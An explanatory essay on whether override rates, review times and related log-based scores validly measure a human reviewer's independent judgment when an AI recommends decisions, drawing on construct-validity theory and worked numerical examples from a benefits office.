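# Do measures of human judgment under AI assistance measure independent capability? Construct validity, gaming and drift

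## Measuring human judgment when an AI helps

Many people now make decisions at work with recommendations from an AI system, and the software records what they do with them. Employers and regulators have begun to use these records as evidence of whether people check the advice and whether they could still do the job without it. This use raises a question of construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended attribute. Psychologists have debated construct validity since the 1950s, mostly about personality and intelligence tests, and much of what they worked out also applies to these records.

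Suppose an AI system in a benefits office recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim, and a human reviewer looks at the claim and accepts or rejects the recommendation. In one week she handles 200 claims and rejects eight recommendations. Her manager's dashboard shows an override rate of 4 per cent and a median review time of 45 seconds. Both figures are indicators, which are numbers that an organisation computes from a person's interaction with an AI system and treats as signs of that person's judgment. But the manager would like to know the reviewer's independent capability, meaning how well she would decide claims without the AI's help.

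### What the log holds

The dashboard draws on a log that records, for each claim, the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's final decision, when she opened and closed the case, and any edits she made to the decision letter. If the office has set up the software to collect her verdict before showing the recommendation, the log also records that first verdict.

Recording a reviewer's judgment before she sees the AI's recommendation takes time, but it is valuable. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a count of accepted recommendations does not distinguish people who relied on the AI from people whose own judgment already agreed with it. A reviewer who would have refused a claim anyway leaves the same entry as one who refused it only because the AI recommended refusal. A recorded first judgment at least shows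 when a reviewer changed her mind. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build and test software, even treats the proportion of decisions with such a record as an indicator in its own right.

However carefully the office keeps the log, it doesn't show which of the AI's recommendations were correct. If the AI was wrong about eight of the 200 claims, a reviewer who rejected exactly those eight recommendations and a reviewer who rejected eight correct ones would both have an override rate of 4 per cent. Appeals might later reveal some of the errors, but not a representative sample of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may not file objections because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them.

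The logs also lack the decision the reviewer would have made alone, and better logging can't supply it because she never made that decision. Her first judgment comes close, but she gave it knowing that a second opinion was about to appear, so she may not have tried as hard as she would have alone. The software may also have selected the facts she saw.

### Who reads the numbers

Bodies that check whether human oversight is real can use these figures. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers: some people correct single outputs in real time, developers monitor the system's aggregate behaviour, and compliance officers enforce the rules. The benefits reviewer works in the real-time layer, while the people who read her override rate work in the other two.

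In Britain, the figures are relevant to whether a decision legally counts as solely automated. A decision does if it lacks meaningful human involvement, and extra safeguards then apply. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs one candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. A log would show a human decision in both cases. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO asked for monitoring reports that flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they assessed its output. The ICO's current checklist, *Human review*, calls for a log of overrides with the reasons for each, and for caseloads that a person can manage.

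Employers therefore have a reason to want good numbers, but some have little human oversight to report. In March 2026, the ICO reported on its dealings with more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

Agreement rates and review times are already used to question whether people exercise their own judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS allows that this may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves. *Signals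 in the Noise* (2026) treats twenty-second approvals of military targets as a sign of rubber-stamping. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further, claiming that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing at all. That inference is fair only over a long enough run. If the machine errs once in a thousand claims, a perfect reviewer of 200 claims a week will find nothing to reject in about four weeks out of five.

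AI developers care about measuring human judgment because many of their products depend on a person to check the AI's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which relied primarily on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2 per cent and the other at 29.6 per cent. A developer who plans for human review in this way assumes that the review works. For research inside AI laboratories, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how human researchers spend their time and whether AI systems add to the demand for oversight.

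Teachers face a version of this problem when a student hands in an essay written with a chatbot and they have to work out what the student can do. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick observed that schools use portfolios to draw conclusions about a student's knowledge and skills as well as the quality of the work, and that these conclusions have to meet the same standards as conclusions from a test. His definition of a score covers any summary of regularities in what people do, so it includes an override rate.

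### Four accounts of construct validity

The traditional way to check a test is to compare it with a criterion, an outcome people accept as the thing they care about. An employer need not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts good work. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked what to do when no available criterion is good enough. The benefits office is nearly in this position. It could test the reviewer on a day without the AI (a withdrawal test), but that too would sample one day's work on one batch of claims.

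Cronbach and Meehl proposed a network of expected relations, which they called a nomological network. Anyone who claims that a score measures an attribute has to say what else should be true if the claim is right, and at least some of these expectations must concern things that people can observe. In their invented example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Further findings favor anxiety, because the test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which a measure of ambition should correlate with.

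Review time would need a network of this sort before anyone could treat 45 seconds as a sign that a reviewer did or didn't exercise judgment. Reviewers should take longer on claims where the AI is wrong. Among reviewers with similar claims, those who take longer should do better once the AI is gone. Review times should also be nearly unrelated to how slowly a person reads. If that last expectation fails, Cronbach and Meehl show how to calculate the minimum share of the score's reliable variance that is irrelevant to the attribute being measured. When the attribute is by definition independent of another variable, that minimum is the square of the correlation between the score and that variable. For example, if median review times correlated .60 with slowness of reading, at least 36 per cent of the reliable variation among reviewers would be unrelated to judgment.

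Cronbach and Meehl add that people who use a score must accept roughly the same network, or evidence that convinces one of them will not convince another. A regulator may take "judgment" to mean that the reviewer catches bad recommendations, while her employer takes it to mean that she could run the desk during an outage. The same study could support the regulator's reading of the dashboard and undermine the employer's. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

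Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of the idea into a procedure. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that both affect the scores. Researchers should therefore measure several traits by several methods and tabulate all the correlations. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method (discriminant evidence). Real data often failed to meet these standards. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the ratings mostly reflected the rating method.

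If quick reviewers in the benefits office also seldom override the AI, the two indicators provide only weak support for each other because both come from the same log, queue and interface. Deadline pressure could affect both, as could a rejection form that takes a minute to fill in. Agreement between review time and a withdrawal test would be much stronger evidence. Research on coding agents also gives some reason to doubt such indicators. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates how well people think they oversaw an agent, what they visibly did to check its work, and whether they found and fixed a defect planted by the experimenters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study of 36 people in which participants were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault.

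Messick divided the ways a score can mislead into construct underrepresentation, where the measure covers too little of the attribute, and construct-irrelevant variance, where it picks up something else. Review time has both problems. It records how long a case stayed open but not whether the reviewer knows the benefit rules, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists time as only one of five conditions for effective review, along with competence, information, a judgment before the verdict, and vigilance. Review time also varies with the length of the file, the speed of the connection and the type of task. For example, the EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

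What counts as irrelevant depends on the attribute being measured, and Messick admitted that this is contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of broader mathematical competence. Similarly, a reviewer may have learned that an AI mishandles claims from self-employed people, and she may catch its errors for that reason alone. The office wants her to have that knowledge, so it belongs in a measure of oversight, but it contaminates a measure of what she could do without the AI.

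Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the emphasis on correlations altogether. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They argue that researchers should study how the attribute produces the score rather than how it relates to other attributes. Review time is a poor measure by this standard. An expert who knows the rules and a bored novice who has stopped reading may both settle a routine claim in twenty seconds. On an odd claim, a capable reviewer may take longer because others don't notice that there is something to look into. An office could find a fairly strong correlation between time and skill without knowing which of these processes produced it.

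In practice the two camps are closer than their definitions suggest. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, and Messick thought that studying the process directly possibly gave the most illuminating evidence. Still, the causal question seems the better one to ask when a tool's maker keeps updating it. Understanding why capable reviewers take longer might give us reason to expect the same correlation after the next update, which last year's correlation alone does not.

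Borsboom and his co-authors argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that models of differences between people do not by themselves support causal conclusions about one person. Even if slower reviewers turned out to be more capable, a fall in one reviewer's median review time from 60 seconds to 45 would not show that she had lost skill, because she may have learned the job.

### From a click to a decision about a person

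Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) proposed a more practical approach, which is to write out every inference and assumption between the responses and the use of the scores, then ask whether each is plausible. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for simulation training and other fields, lists the usual steps and the evidence each needs. For the benefits reviewer, the argument must link her clicks to a score, the score to her typical behaviour, that behaviour to her capability, and her capability to an action the office takes.

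The rules for coding clicks greatly affect the resulting score. If a caseworker accepts a recommendation to refuse a claim and then rewrites the reasons in the letter, the log may record plain acceptance. If she rejects a recommendation because the claimant's name is misspelt, the log records an override. The timer runs while she answers the phone, and it misses the minutes she spent on the paper file beforehand. Text from a language model is even harder to code because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a person can adopt one part of an output and discard the rest.

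A reviewer's score from one week may not show how she usually works, because it depends on the few claims where the AI is wrong. Suppose she reviews 200 claims and the AI makes a bad recommendation on 3 per cent of them, or six, which an auditor later identifies. If she catches five, her detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects) is 83 per cent. But a reviewer who catches bad recommendations only half the time, independently from case to case, would catch at least five of the six with a probability of 7/64, or about 11 per cent. A manager with nine such reviewers should expect about one of them to score that well in any given week. Measuring over more weeks would help, as long as the claims stay similar and the reviewer doesn't know which weeks the auditor will examine.

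Her behaviour, even once the office knows it well, has causes other than her capability. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had formal authority to override it. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Those advisers' override rate therefore reflected their managers' wishes at least as much as their own judgment. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated welfare debt notices, staff understood enough to override the system and in theory had the power to, but targets for the number of notices led many of them not to check. The EDPS also cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Since experienced radiologists know how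 to read a mammogram, following bad advice is weak evidence that a person lacks the skill to work without advice. This is probably the most fragile of the four inferences.

Even if the office knew her capability, it would still have to decide whether to retrain her, move her, change her caseload or tell a regulator that a competent human checks every claim. Messick wanted the consequences of using a score to count as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this puts two incompatible concerns under one name, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. Cizek's separation is more useful for dashboards, because a score can measure capability accurately and still be a poor basis for a decision. The law firm Stevens & Bolton, in its summary of the ICO's updated guidance, explains that a human decision-maker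 must have real authority and be able to challenge the automated output. A capable reviewer whose manager forbids overrides would fail that test. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and her skill is only one contribution to that. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* cautions that frequent corrections need not mean good oversight either, and recommends that people review actual cases alongside the metrics. If the office ties her pay to the 45 seconds, she also has a reason to leave the window open while she does something else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target.

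## Independent capability and whether it is the right target

A manager who asks whether a benefits reviewer can still judge for herself may mean any of four things: whether the reviewer could decide today's claims without the AI, notices when the AI is wrong, is keeping her skill over the months, or knows how good her own judgment is. People call all four "independent capability", but strictly the term covers only the first. A person can be good at one and bad at another, so each needs its own test.

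### Four abilities under one name

The office can test whether the reviewer can do the task alone by switching off the AI and giving her new claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. A good result doesn't guarantee that she will do well once the AI is back. The experienced radiologists who were misled by an AI's wrong suggestions presumably read mammograms well alone, and a test without suggestions couldn't have shown whether they would defer to wrong ones.

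To test whether she notices the AI's mistakes, the office can use seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong recommendation hidden among ordinary ones. It also has to count the correct recommendations she rejects. Suppose 20 of 200 recommendations are wrong. If she rejects 15 of those and 9 of the correct ones, her detection rate is 75 per cent. A colleague who rejects 15 of the wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones has the same detection rate, but has rejected half of the correct recommendations. The detection rate also depends on how subtle the errors are. Someone with no training in benefit law will query a recommendation to pay a claimant £90,000 a week, but still be unable to work out what an ordinary claimant is owed. If all the seeded errors were that absurd, a novice and an expert would have the same detection rate.

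Measuring how skill changes over months requires repeated tests without the AI. A trainee who scores 55 in January and 65 in June is still worse at the job than a veteran who has gone from 90 to 80, but only the veteran seems to be losing skill. *Borrowed or kept?* describes an experiment that partly measures such changes.

Some participants wrote an essay by forming their own position before consulting an AI, some adopted the AI's text with minimal change, and some used no AI. Everyone then wrote a second essay without AI, which graders scored blind. The second essay measures what the writers retained without the AI's help, but only immediately afterwards. Even a longer study of this kind would measure learned skills, which depend on practice, and would reveal little about basic capacities such as working memory and attention. ČT24's *AI může poškodit dovednosti, varuje studie. Záleží ale,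 jak ji lidé používají*, from Czech public television, covers a review in which researchers draw this distinction.

The office can test whether she knows how good her judgment is by asking how sure she is of each answer and comparing that with the results. If she says she is 90 per cent sure on each of 50 claims and gets 35 right, she is overconfident by 20 points. Self-knowledge can matter more than a modest difference in skill, because a weak reviewer who recognises the claims that are beyond her can pass them to a colleague. Help from an AI doesn't necessarily bring self-knowledge. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which a language model improved people's logical reasoning, but they remained poor judges of their own performance. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who overrate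 themselves may also ignore good advice.

Asking people how capable they feel is no substitute for such a test. Digi24's *Utilizatorii serviciilor de inteligență artificială*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 2,000 adults in which nearly four in five thought they could keep up their performance at work or university if AI vanished tomorrow. Yet 86 per cent said that AI regularly let them complete tasks they couldn't otherwise do. If the same people answered both questions, nearly two-thirds or more must have said both. Both answers could be true for people whose extra tasks fall outside their ordinary duties, but it is hard to believe that this applies to all of them.

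The four abilities are probably correlated to some extent. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* reports on a new test of organisational decision-making. A statistical model with a single underlying ability fitted the scores poorly. A model with three abilities fitted better, though still below the usual standards, and the three correlated strongly. One good test might therefore be enough to rank a large group of people roughly, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular reviewer, who is excellent alone, defers too readily to AI.

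### Why assisted work cannot display capability

The log doesn't show what the reviewer would have decided alone, and nobody can work that out from the decisions she made with the AI. If the AI is right about 95 of 100 claims and she accepts every recommendation, she gets 95 right, whether she would have gotten 93 or 50 right alone. Watching her for another year in the same conditions wouldn't narrow down her unaided score.

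Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues write the outcome of an assisted task as a function of the person's state, the AI system, how the system delivers its help, and the task and its circumstances. When accuracy in the office rises from 95 to 97 per cent after a software update, the reviewers may have improved, stayed the same or got worse. Schools have the same difficulty. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* argues that the contributions of student, system and teacher become so mixed in the final product that its quality cannot show what the student would achieve independently. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) notes that scores on AI-assisted language tests may reflect prompting strategy, familiarity with the tool and awareness of the institution's AI policy, as well as language.

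Random assignment alone doesn't remove the problem. If an office gives the AI to a random half of its reviewers and they decide more claims correctly than the other half, it has good evidence that access to the AI improves decisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that when the outcome measure is weak, a trial may show that scores rose with AI but can't credibly show that human capability did. To find out whether its reviewers became more capable, the office would have to test both halves without the AI.

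In experiments on hiring and startup investing, Cowgill and his co-authors estimated that letting applicants and founders use ChatGPT for their writing made employers and investors 4 to 9 per cent less accurate at screening them. But it improved accuracy for people from non-English-speaking countries. A likely reason is that their unaided writing had reflected their English more than their ability. If so, removing the AI would have made the measure less accurate for them.

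A test of performance without the AI also needs to specify which other resources the reviewer can use. During an outage she would probably still have her rulebook and her colleagues, so a test that takes those away would underestimate how well she would cope. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent on very difficult diagnostic cases, against 80 per cent or more for an AI system. The physicians were generalists, and the experimenters did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. Their score is therefore weak evidence of how they would do in a hospital whose AI had stopped working.

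### Fluent dependence

Anderson and Zaza (2026) use the term "fluent dependence" for cases where AI-assisted work meets the standards of the person judging it, but the worker hasn't developed the capability the work appears to demonstrate. According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, Anderson and Zaza treat this as a problem of construct validity. The standards may be sensible, since a clear and legally correct decision letter is good whoever wrote it. But the letter is weaker evidence of the reviewer's capability than it was when she had to write it herself, when that inference was fairly safe.

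Anderson and Zaza propose pairing a task done with AI and a task done after its withdrawal. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues write the result as a simple difference:

gap = score with AI − score without AI

If a trainee's letters score 85 with the AI and 60 without it, the gap is 25 points. Someone who took the assisted letters for her own work would overestimate her unassisted score by that amount.

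The gap doesn't measure her skill. If a better model raises the score of her assisted letters to 95, the gap grows to 35 though her skill hasn't changed. An expert who scores 80 alone and 95 with help has a gap of 15, while a novice who scores 40 alone and can't get above 50 with the tool has a gap of 10. The word "dependence" also suggests that someone has come to rely on the tool over time, which two scores from one day can't show.

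*A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* describes a similar pattern, called autopilot performance, with more conditions. Learners on autopilot produce high-quality work with AI, but they do little planning or checking, transfer poorly to new tasks and perform poorly without the AI. These conditions help exclude experts who are simply using a good tool.

### Residual human states

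The trainee who scores 60 without the AI may have scored 40 when she joined the office, or 75. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues deal with this by comparing histories. They call what a person carries forward from a period of working with AI a residual human state, and define the effect of that period relative to an alternative from the same starting point:

residual effect = state after the actual history − state after the comparison history

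The comparison history can include AI use. For example, reviewers could use the same system for six months but record their own verdict before seeing each recommendation.

Suppose two groups of trainees each score 50 points on a test without AI. For the next six months, one group always sees the AI's recommendation before giving a verdict, and the other records its own verdict first. Tested again without AI, the recommendation-first group scores 60 and the other scores 70. With the AI, the recommendation-first group scores 90. It has gained 10 points of skill, but its assisted score overstates that skill by 30 points, and it is 10 points behind the other group. A manager with only one of these three figures could honestly report that the trainees were improving, that they were dependent on the AI, or that the software was holding them back.

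The state has several components, including competence, readiness to rely on AI, awareness of one's own performance, and acquired biases. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use a study by Vicente and colleagues to illustrate why one score may not be enough. In that study of 86 medical students, some trained with a simulated AI that was systematically wrong about one class of difficult cases. When these students later worked alone, they were slightly more accurate than the others on cases where the AI had been right, but they also repeated its error. An average over all the cases would have hidden this pattern. Still, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that a single shifted threshold for classifying cases could explain both results, and that the original significance tests wrongly treated each student's answers as independent.

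Results also depend on when people are tested. Corbett and Tangen found that a personalised AI dialogue initially reduced misconceptions about psychology more than a textbook refutation did, and that both still reduced them more than a neutral dialogue two months later. If the difference between two such groups shrinks, the AI group may have forgotten what it learned or the other group may have caught up. Researchers who find no difference can't conclude that skill survived unless they also show that any remaining difference is too small to matter.

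The framework is mainly a way to state comparisons clearly. An employer still has to choose which comparison to make, and that choice can determine the conclusion. The same software might look harmful compared with an ideal training programme but helpful compared with the training the office actually provides.

### The case for testing people with their tools

Some people would say that the reviewer's skill without the AI is the wrong thing to measure in the first place. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

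1. Competence at a job is the ability to do it well with the tools that people in that job ordinarily use.
2. AI is becoming one of those tools.
3. The AI will be there whenever the person does the job.
4. An assessment should reproduce the conditions of the work that it is supposed to predict.
5. Therefore employers should assess people with the AI, and a score without it measures the wrong thing.

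The usual example is the accountant. Nobody tests accountants without software, and adding slowly on paper doesn't make them worse at their jobs. Using AI well also seems to be a separate skill. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) distinguishes it from experience in the field where people apply the AI. A test without AI would not measure this skill. Similarly, if a university's students do most of their writing with AI, an essay written without it in an exam hall may be a poor guide to their coursework.

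Some supporters of the argument go further and count the tool as part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that an external object can be part of someone's thinking if it is reliably available, easy to access and automatically endorsed. Their example was Otto, who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Margondai and colleagues reply that nobody should automatically endorse what a language model writes, so a person who uses one well is consulting it and has not made it part of her mind in Clark and Chalmers' sense. This is a problem for defending AI-assisted oversight on these grounds, because the reviewer who comes closest to meeting the conditions is one who accepts every recommendation without checking it.

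But the argument doesn't depend on the extended mind, because it would be odd to take away the accountant's software even if it isn't part of her mind. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that a drop in performance without a tool may only mean that something useful is missing, not that there has been damage. Margondai and colleagues report that two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

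### Where the argument fails

Outages are the obvious objection to premise 3, but they justify less testing than one might expect. If the AI is down for 1 per cent of a 250-day working year, the benefits office loses two and a half days and can probably catch up. An emergency department can't wait, but it only needs enough staff who can work without AI, which may not be all of them. People may also keep some of what they learned from using AI. ZNetwork's *the other thing work produces* describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which those already used to an AI assistant retained some of their improvement when it became unavailable.

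Wrong advice is a more serious difficulty because it undermines the comparison with accounting software. The accountant can leave the addition to the software because it adds correctly, but she still has to notice if somebody has entered the same invoice twice. An AI that recommends whether to pay a claim is doing the equivalent of checking for the duplicate invoice.

Reviewers may not need to be able to do the whole task alone, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Someone who couldn't solve an equation can still check a solution by substituting it back in. But for many benefits claims, the only way to check a recommendation is to read the file and decide the claim. Unaided skill therefore matters more when checking amounts to redoing the work. In those cases, a reviewer who fails a test without the AI is unlikely to catch the AI's subtler mistakes, though passing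 the test doesn't show that she will catch them, as the radiologists demonstrate.

Assessing the person and the AI together also may not show how well the person supervises the AI. Suppose the AI alone is right about 95 claims in 100, and the AI with a reviewer is also right about 95. The reviewer may have accepted everything, or she may have corrected three mistakes and introduced three of her own. The joint score can't distinguish these cases, although the office employs her to make a difference to the result. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defends judging the pair by its reliability, but treats a record of good joint performance as only one of several signs, which also include stability when the software changes and support for human competence.

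Someone also has to know the right answers independently of the AI. If the auditors who prepare the seeded errors learned benefit law from the same system, they may have picked up its mistakes, as Vicente's medical students did. Reviewers who share those mistakes would then score better against the auditors' answer key.

Schools often set work to teach a skill rather than to obtain the finished product. Pupils write essays, for example, to learn how to construct an argument. The calculator is a weaker precedent for using AI in schools than it seems. Grace Liu, who studied people's performance after they lost access to a chatbot, told Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) that calculators take over computation, whereas AI lets people offload reasoning across many domains. Margondai and colleagues make a similar distinction but treat it as a hypothesis with limited evidence so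 far. Even in schools, not every skill is worth protecting. *Preserving Human Judgment in AI-Enabled Education* argues that the value of offloading depends on the task, the phase of learning and the competence the teacher wants to develop. A history student who is learning to weigh sources can reasonably let software format her references.

### Which test suits which use

If the office wants to predict how many claims it will decide correctly next month, it should test people with the AI they will actually use, as supporters of assisted testing argue. *When the Target Domain Changes* suggests that score reports may need to state the conditions of the test. That would be sensible here too, because a score of 95 per cent with one system does not guarantee the same score with another.

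Anyone who assures a regulator that a human checks the AI needs evidence about the human. Tests with seeded errors provide the most direct evidence, and a test without the AI is useful support where checking means redoing the work. The joint score helps show whether claimants get correct decisions, but it could be high even when the reviewer is inattentive, if the AI is accurate. When reviewers must also decide which claims to send to a specialist, the evidence should include their confidence ratings.

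Contingency planning requires tests without the AI, which should reproduce the conditions of a real outage and cover enough staff to run the service. Training also requires unassisted tests, repeated at intervals and with a comparison group, because a trainee's assisted work may look competent long before she can do it alone. For hiring, the right test depends on the job. If the work is routine and the AI is reliable, an employer can test applicants with the AI alone. An employer who expects to promote them into auditing the AI should also test them without it.

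## Acceptance, override and reliance scores from decision logs

An office that has never tested its reviewers without the AI can still score them from its decision log. The override rate is the easiest score to compute because it doesn't require knowing the right answers or what reviewers thought before they saw the AI's output. But very different reviewers can have the same rate.

### Two reviewers with one override rate

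A reviewer's override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong (e), on her detection rate (h), and on the share of correct recommendations that she rejects by mistake (f). Wrong recommendations make up a share e of the claims, and she rejects h of them. Correct ones make up the remaining 1 − e, and she rejects f of them. Her override rate is therefore

O = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The acceptance rate is 1 − O, so a manager who knows one learns nothing more from the other.

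Suppose the AI is wrong about 10 per cent of claims. Reviewer A rejects 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of the correct ones. Reviewer B rejects 16 per cent of the wrong ones and 8 per cent of the correct ones. Every claim gets a yes/no decision, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right outcome.

| Per 1,000 claims | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
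| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | 70 | 16 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 900) | 18 | 72 |
| Override rate | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 | 84 |
| Wrong final decisions | 48 (4.8%) | 156 (15.6%) |

A roughly halves the AI's errors, while B does worse than the AI would alone. B is twice as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, so she isn't guessing. But correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so most of her overrides fall on correct ones. In a yes/no task, a reviewer improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right. 70 of A's 88 overrides are right, compared with 16 of B's 88.

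Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the range of results that a given acceptance rate allows. In their example, an AI is right about seven of ten decisions and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations. The person's final accuracy could range from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on which seven the person accepts. By their formula, a reviewer with the same override rate as A and B could get between 1.2 and 18.8 per cent of her decisions wrong.

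If the office knows how often the AI errs, the override rate puts some bounds on a reviewer's performance. If the AI is wrong about 10 per cent of claims and a reviewer overrides 4 per cent, she cannot have caught more than 40 per cent of its mistakes, even if every override was right. Schoeffer and colleagues show that in yes/no tasks, anyone who overrides more than twice as often as the AI errs must do worse than the AI alone. An override rate can therefore prove that a reviewer is missing errors or adding more than she removes, but it cannot prove that she is good at catching them.

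The office can't even apply these limits without knowing the AI's error rate. Police officers using VioGén agreed with 95 per cent of its assessments. That rate is consistent with flawless review if the system erred in 5 per cent of cases, but also with officers rejecting one assessment in twenty at random.

### Ability and reluctance

Even a proven failure to catch errors may have little to do with skill. A third reviewer, C, could tell wrong recommendations from correct ones exactly as well as A, but reject a recommendation only when she is almost certain it is wrong, because her manager dislikes overrides.

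Psychologists separate ability from reluctance with signal detection theory, which Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers have also applied to the detection of AI errors. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A's d′ is about 2.6 and B's is about 0.4. If C has the same d′ as A but catches only 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations, she will reject about 0.2 per cent of the correct ones and override about 4.2 per cent of claims. That is less than half of B's override rate, though C is much better at recognising errors.

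Calculating d′ assumes that the reviewer's sense of how suspicious a claim looks follows a normal curve, with the same width for correct and wrong recommendations, which may not fit real reviewers well. But d′ at least requires the office to count rejections of both correct and wrong recommendations, and a change in the manager's attitude to overrides should affect it much less than the override rate. It still measures how well the reviewer recognises the AI's mistakes, not how well she would decide claims alone.

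### Checking a sample of decisions

To tell A from B, an office can ask a specialist to re-decide some of their claims. About 80 per cent of A's overrides were right, compared with 18 per cent of B's, so checking twenty overrides from each would normally be enough. This check would not show how many errors either had let through.

For that, the specialist also has to look at accepted recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements and asking reviewers to explain their agreements as well as their disagreements. The specialist should expect about three errors among 100 recommendations that A accepted and about nine among 100 that B accepted. With numbers this small, chance can easily hide the difference, so the sample of agreements has to be larger than the sample of overrides.

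A random sample of all the claims would let the office estimate the AI's error rate (e), the override rate (O) and the share of final decisions that are wrong (E). In a yes/no task these are enough to recover the detection rate:

h = (e + O − E) / 2e

For A this gives (0.10 + 0.088 − 0.048) / 0.20 = 0.70, as it should. The reviewer doesn't have to record a first judgment, and the only hard part is finding out the right answers. But the formula fails when there are more than two possible outcomes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, participants chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. A person who rejects a wrong diagnosis of influenza may still choose wrongly between the other two.

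### Review time

Review time has much the same weakness as the override rate, because the average doesn't show how a reviewer divided that time among claims. Suppose one reviewer spends 45 seconds on each of 200 claims, while another approves 180 of them in 15 seconds each and keeps the other 20 open for five and a quarter minutes each. Both average 45 seconds. If the 20 slow claims include the ones that the AI got wrong, the second reviewer may be excellent at judging which claims need checking. But she may also have checked nothing and left those 20 open while she took phone calls.

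Median review time is less distorted by idle time than the mean, but it is also less sensitive to time spent on the claims that matter most, those the AI gets wrong. A 40-minute lunch with a claim open on the screen adds 12 seconds to the mean of 200 claims but almost nothing to the median. However, if the AI is wrong about one claim in ten, a reviewer could spend ten seconds or ten minutes on each of those claims without much effect on her median.

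Review times also depend on which claims a reviewer gets. A sensible office gives its hardest claims to its best reviewers, which makes them look slow. A reviewer's times may fall as she learns the job, then rise when her manager notices and sends her harder work.

Very short decision times are more informative. A reviewer who approves a claim in twenty seconds cannot have read its twelve-page file, though she may not have needed to if the decision depended on a single date. *Signals in the Noise* describes officers who approved military targets that quickly. They were mainly confirming a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the target. Twenty seconds may well be long enough to confirm one characteristic. The approvals are alarming because the officers checked so little else, which nobody could have learned from the decision times alone.

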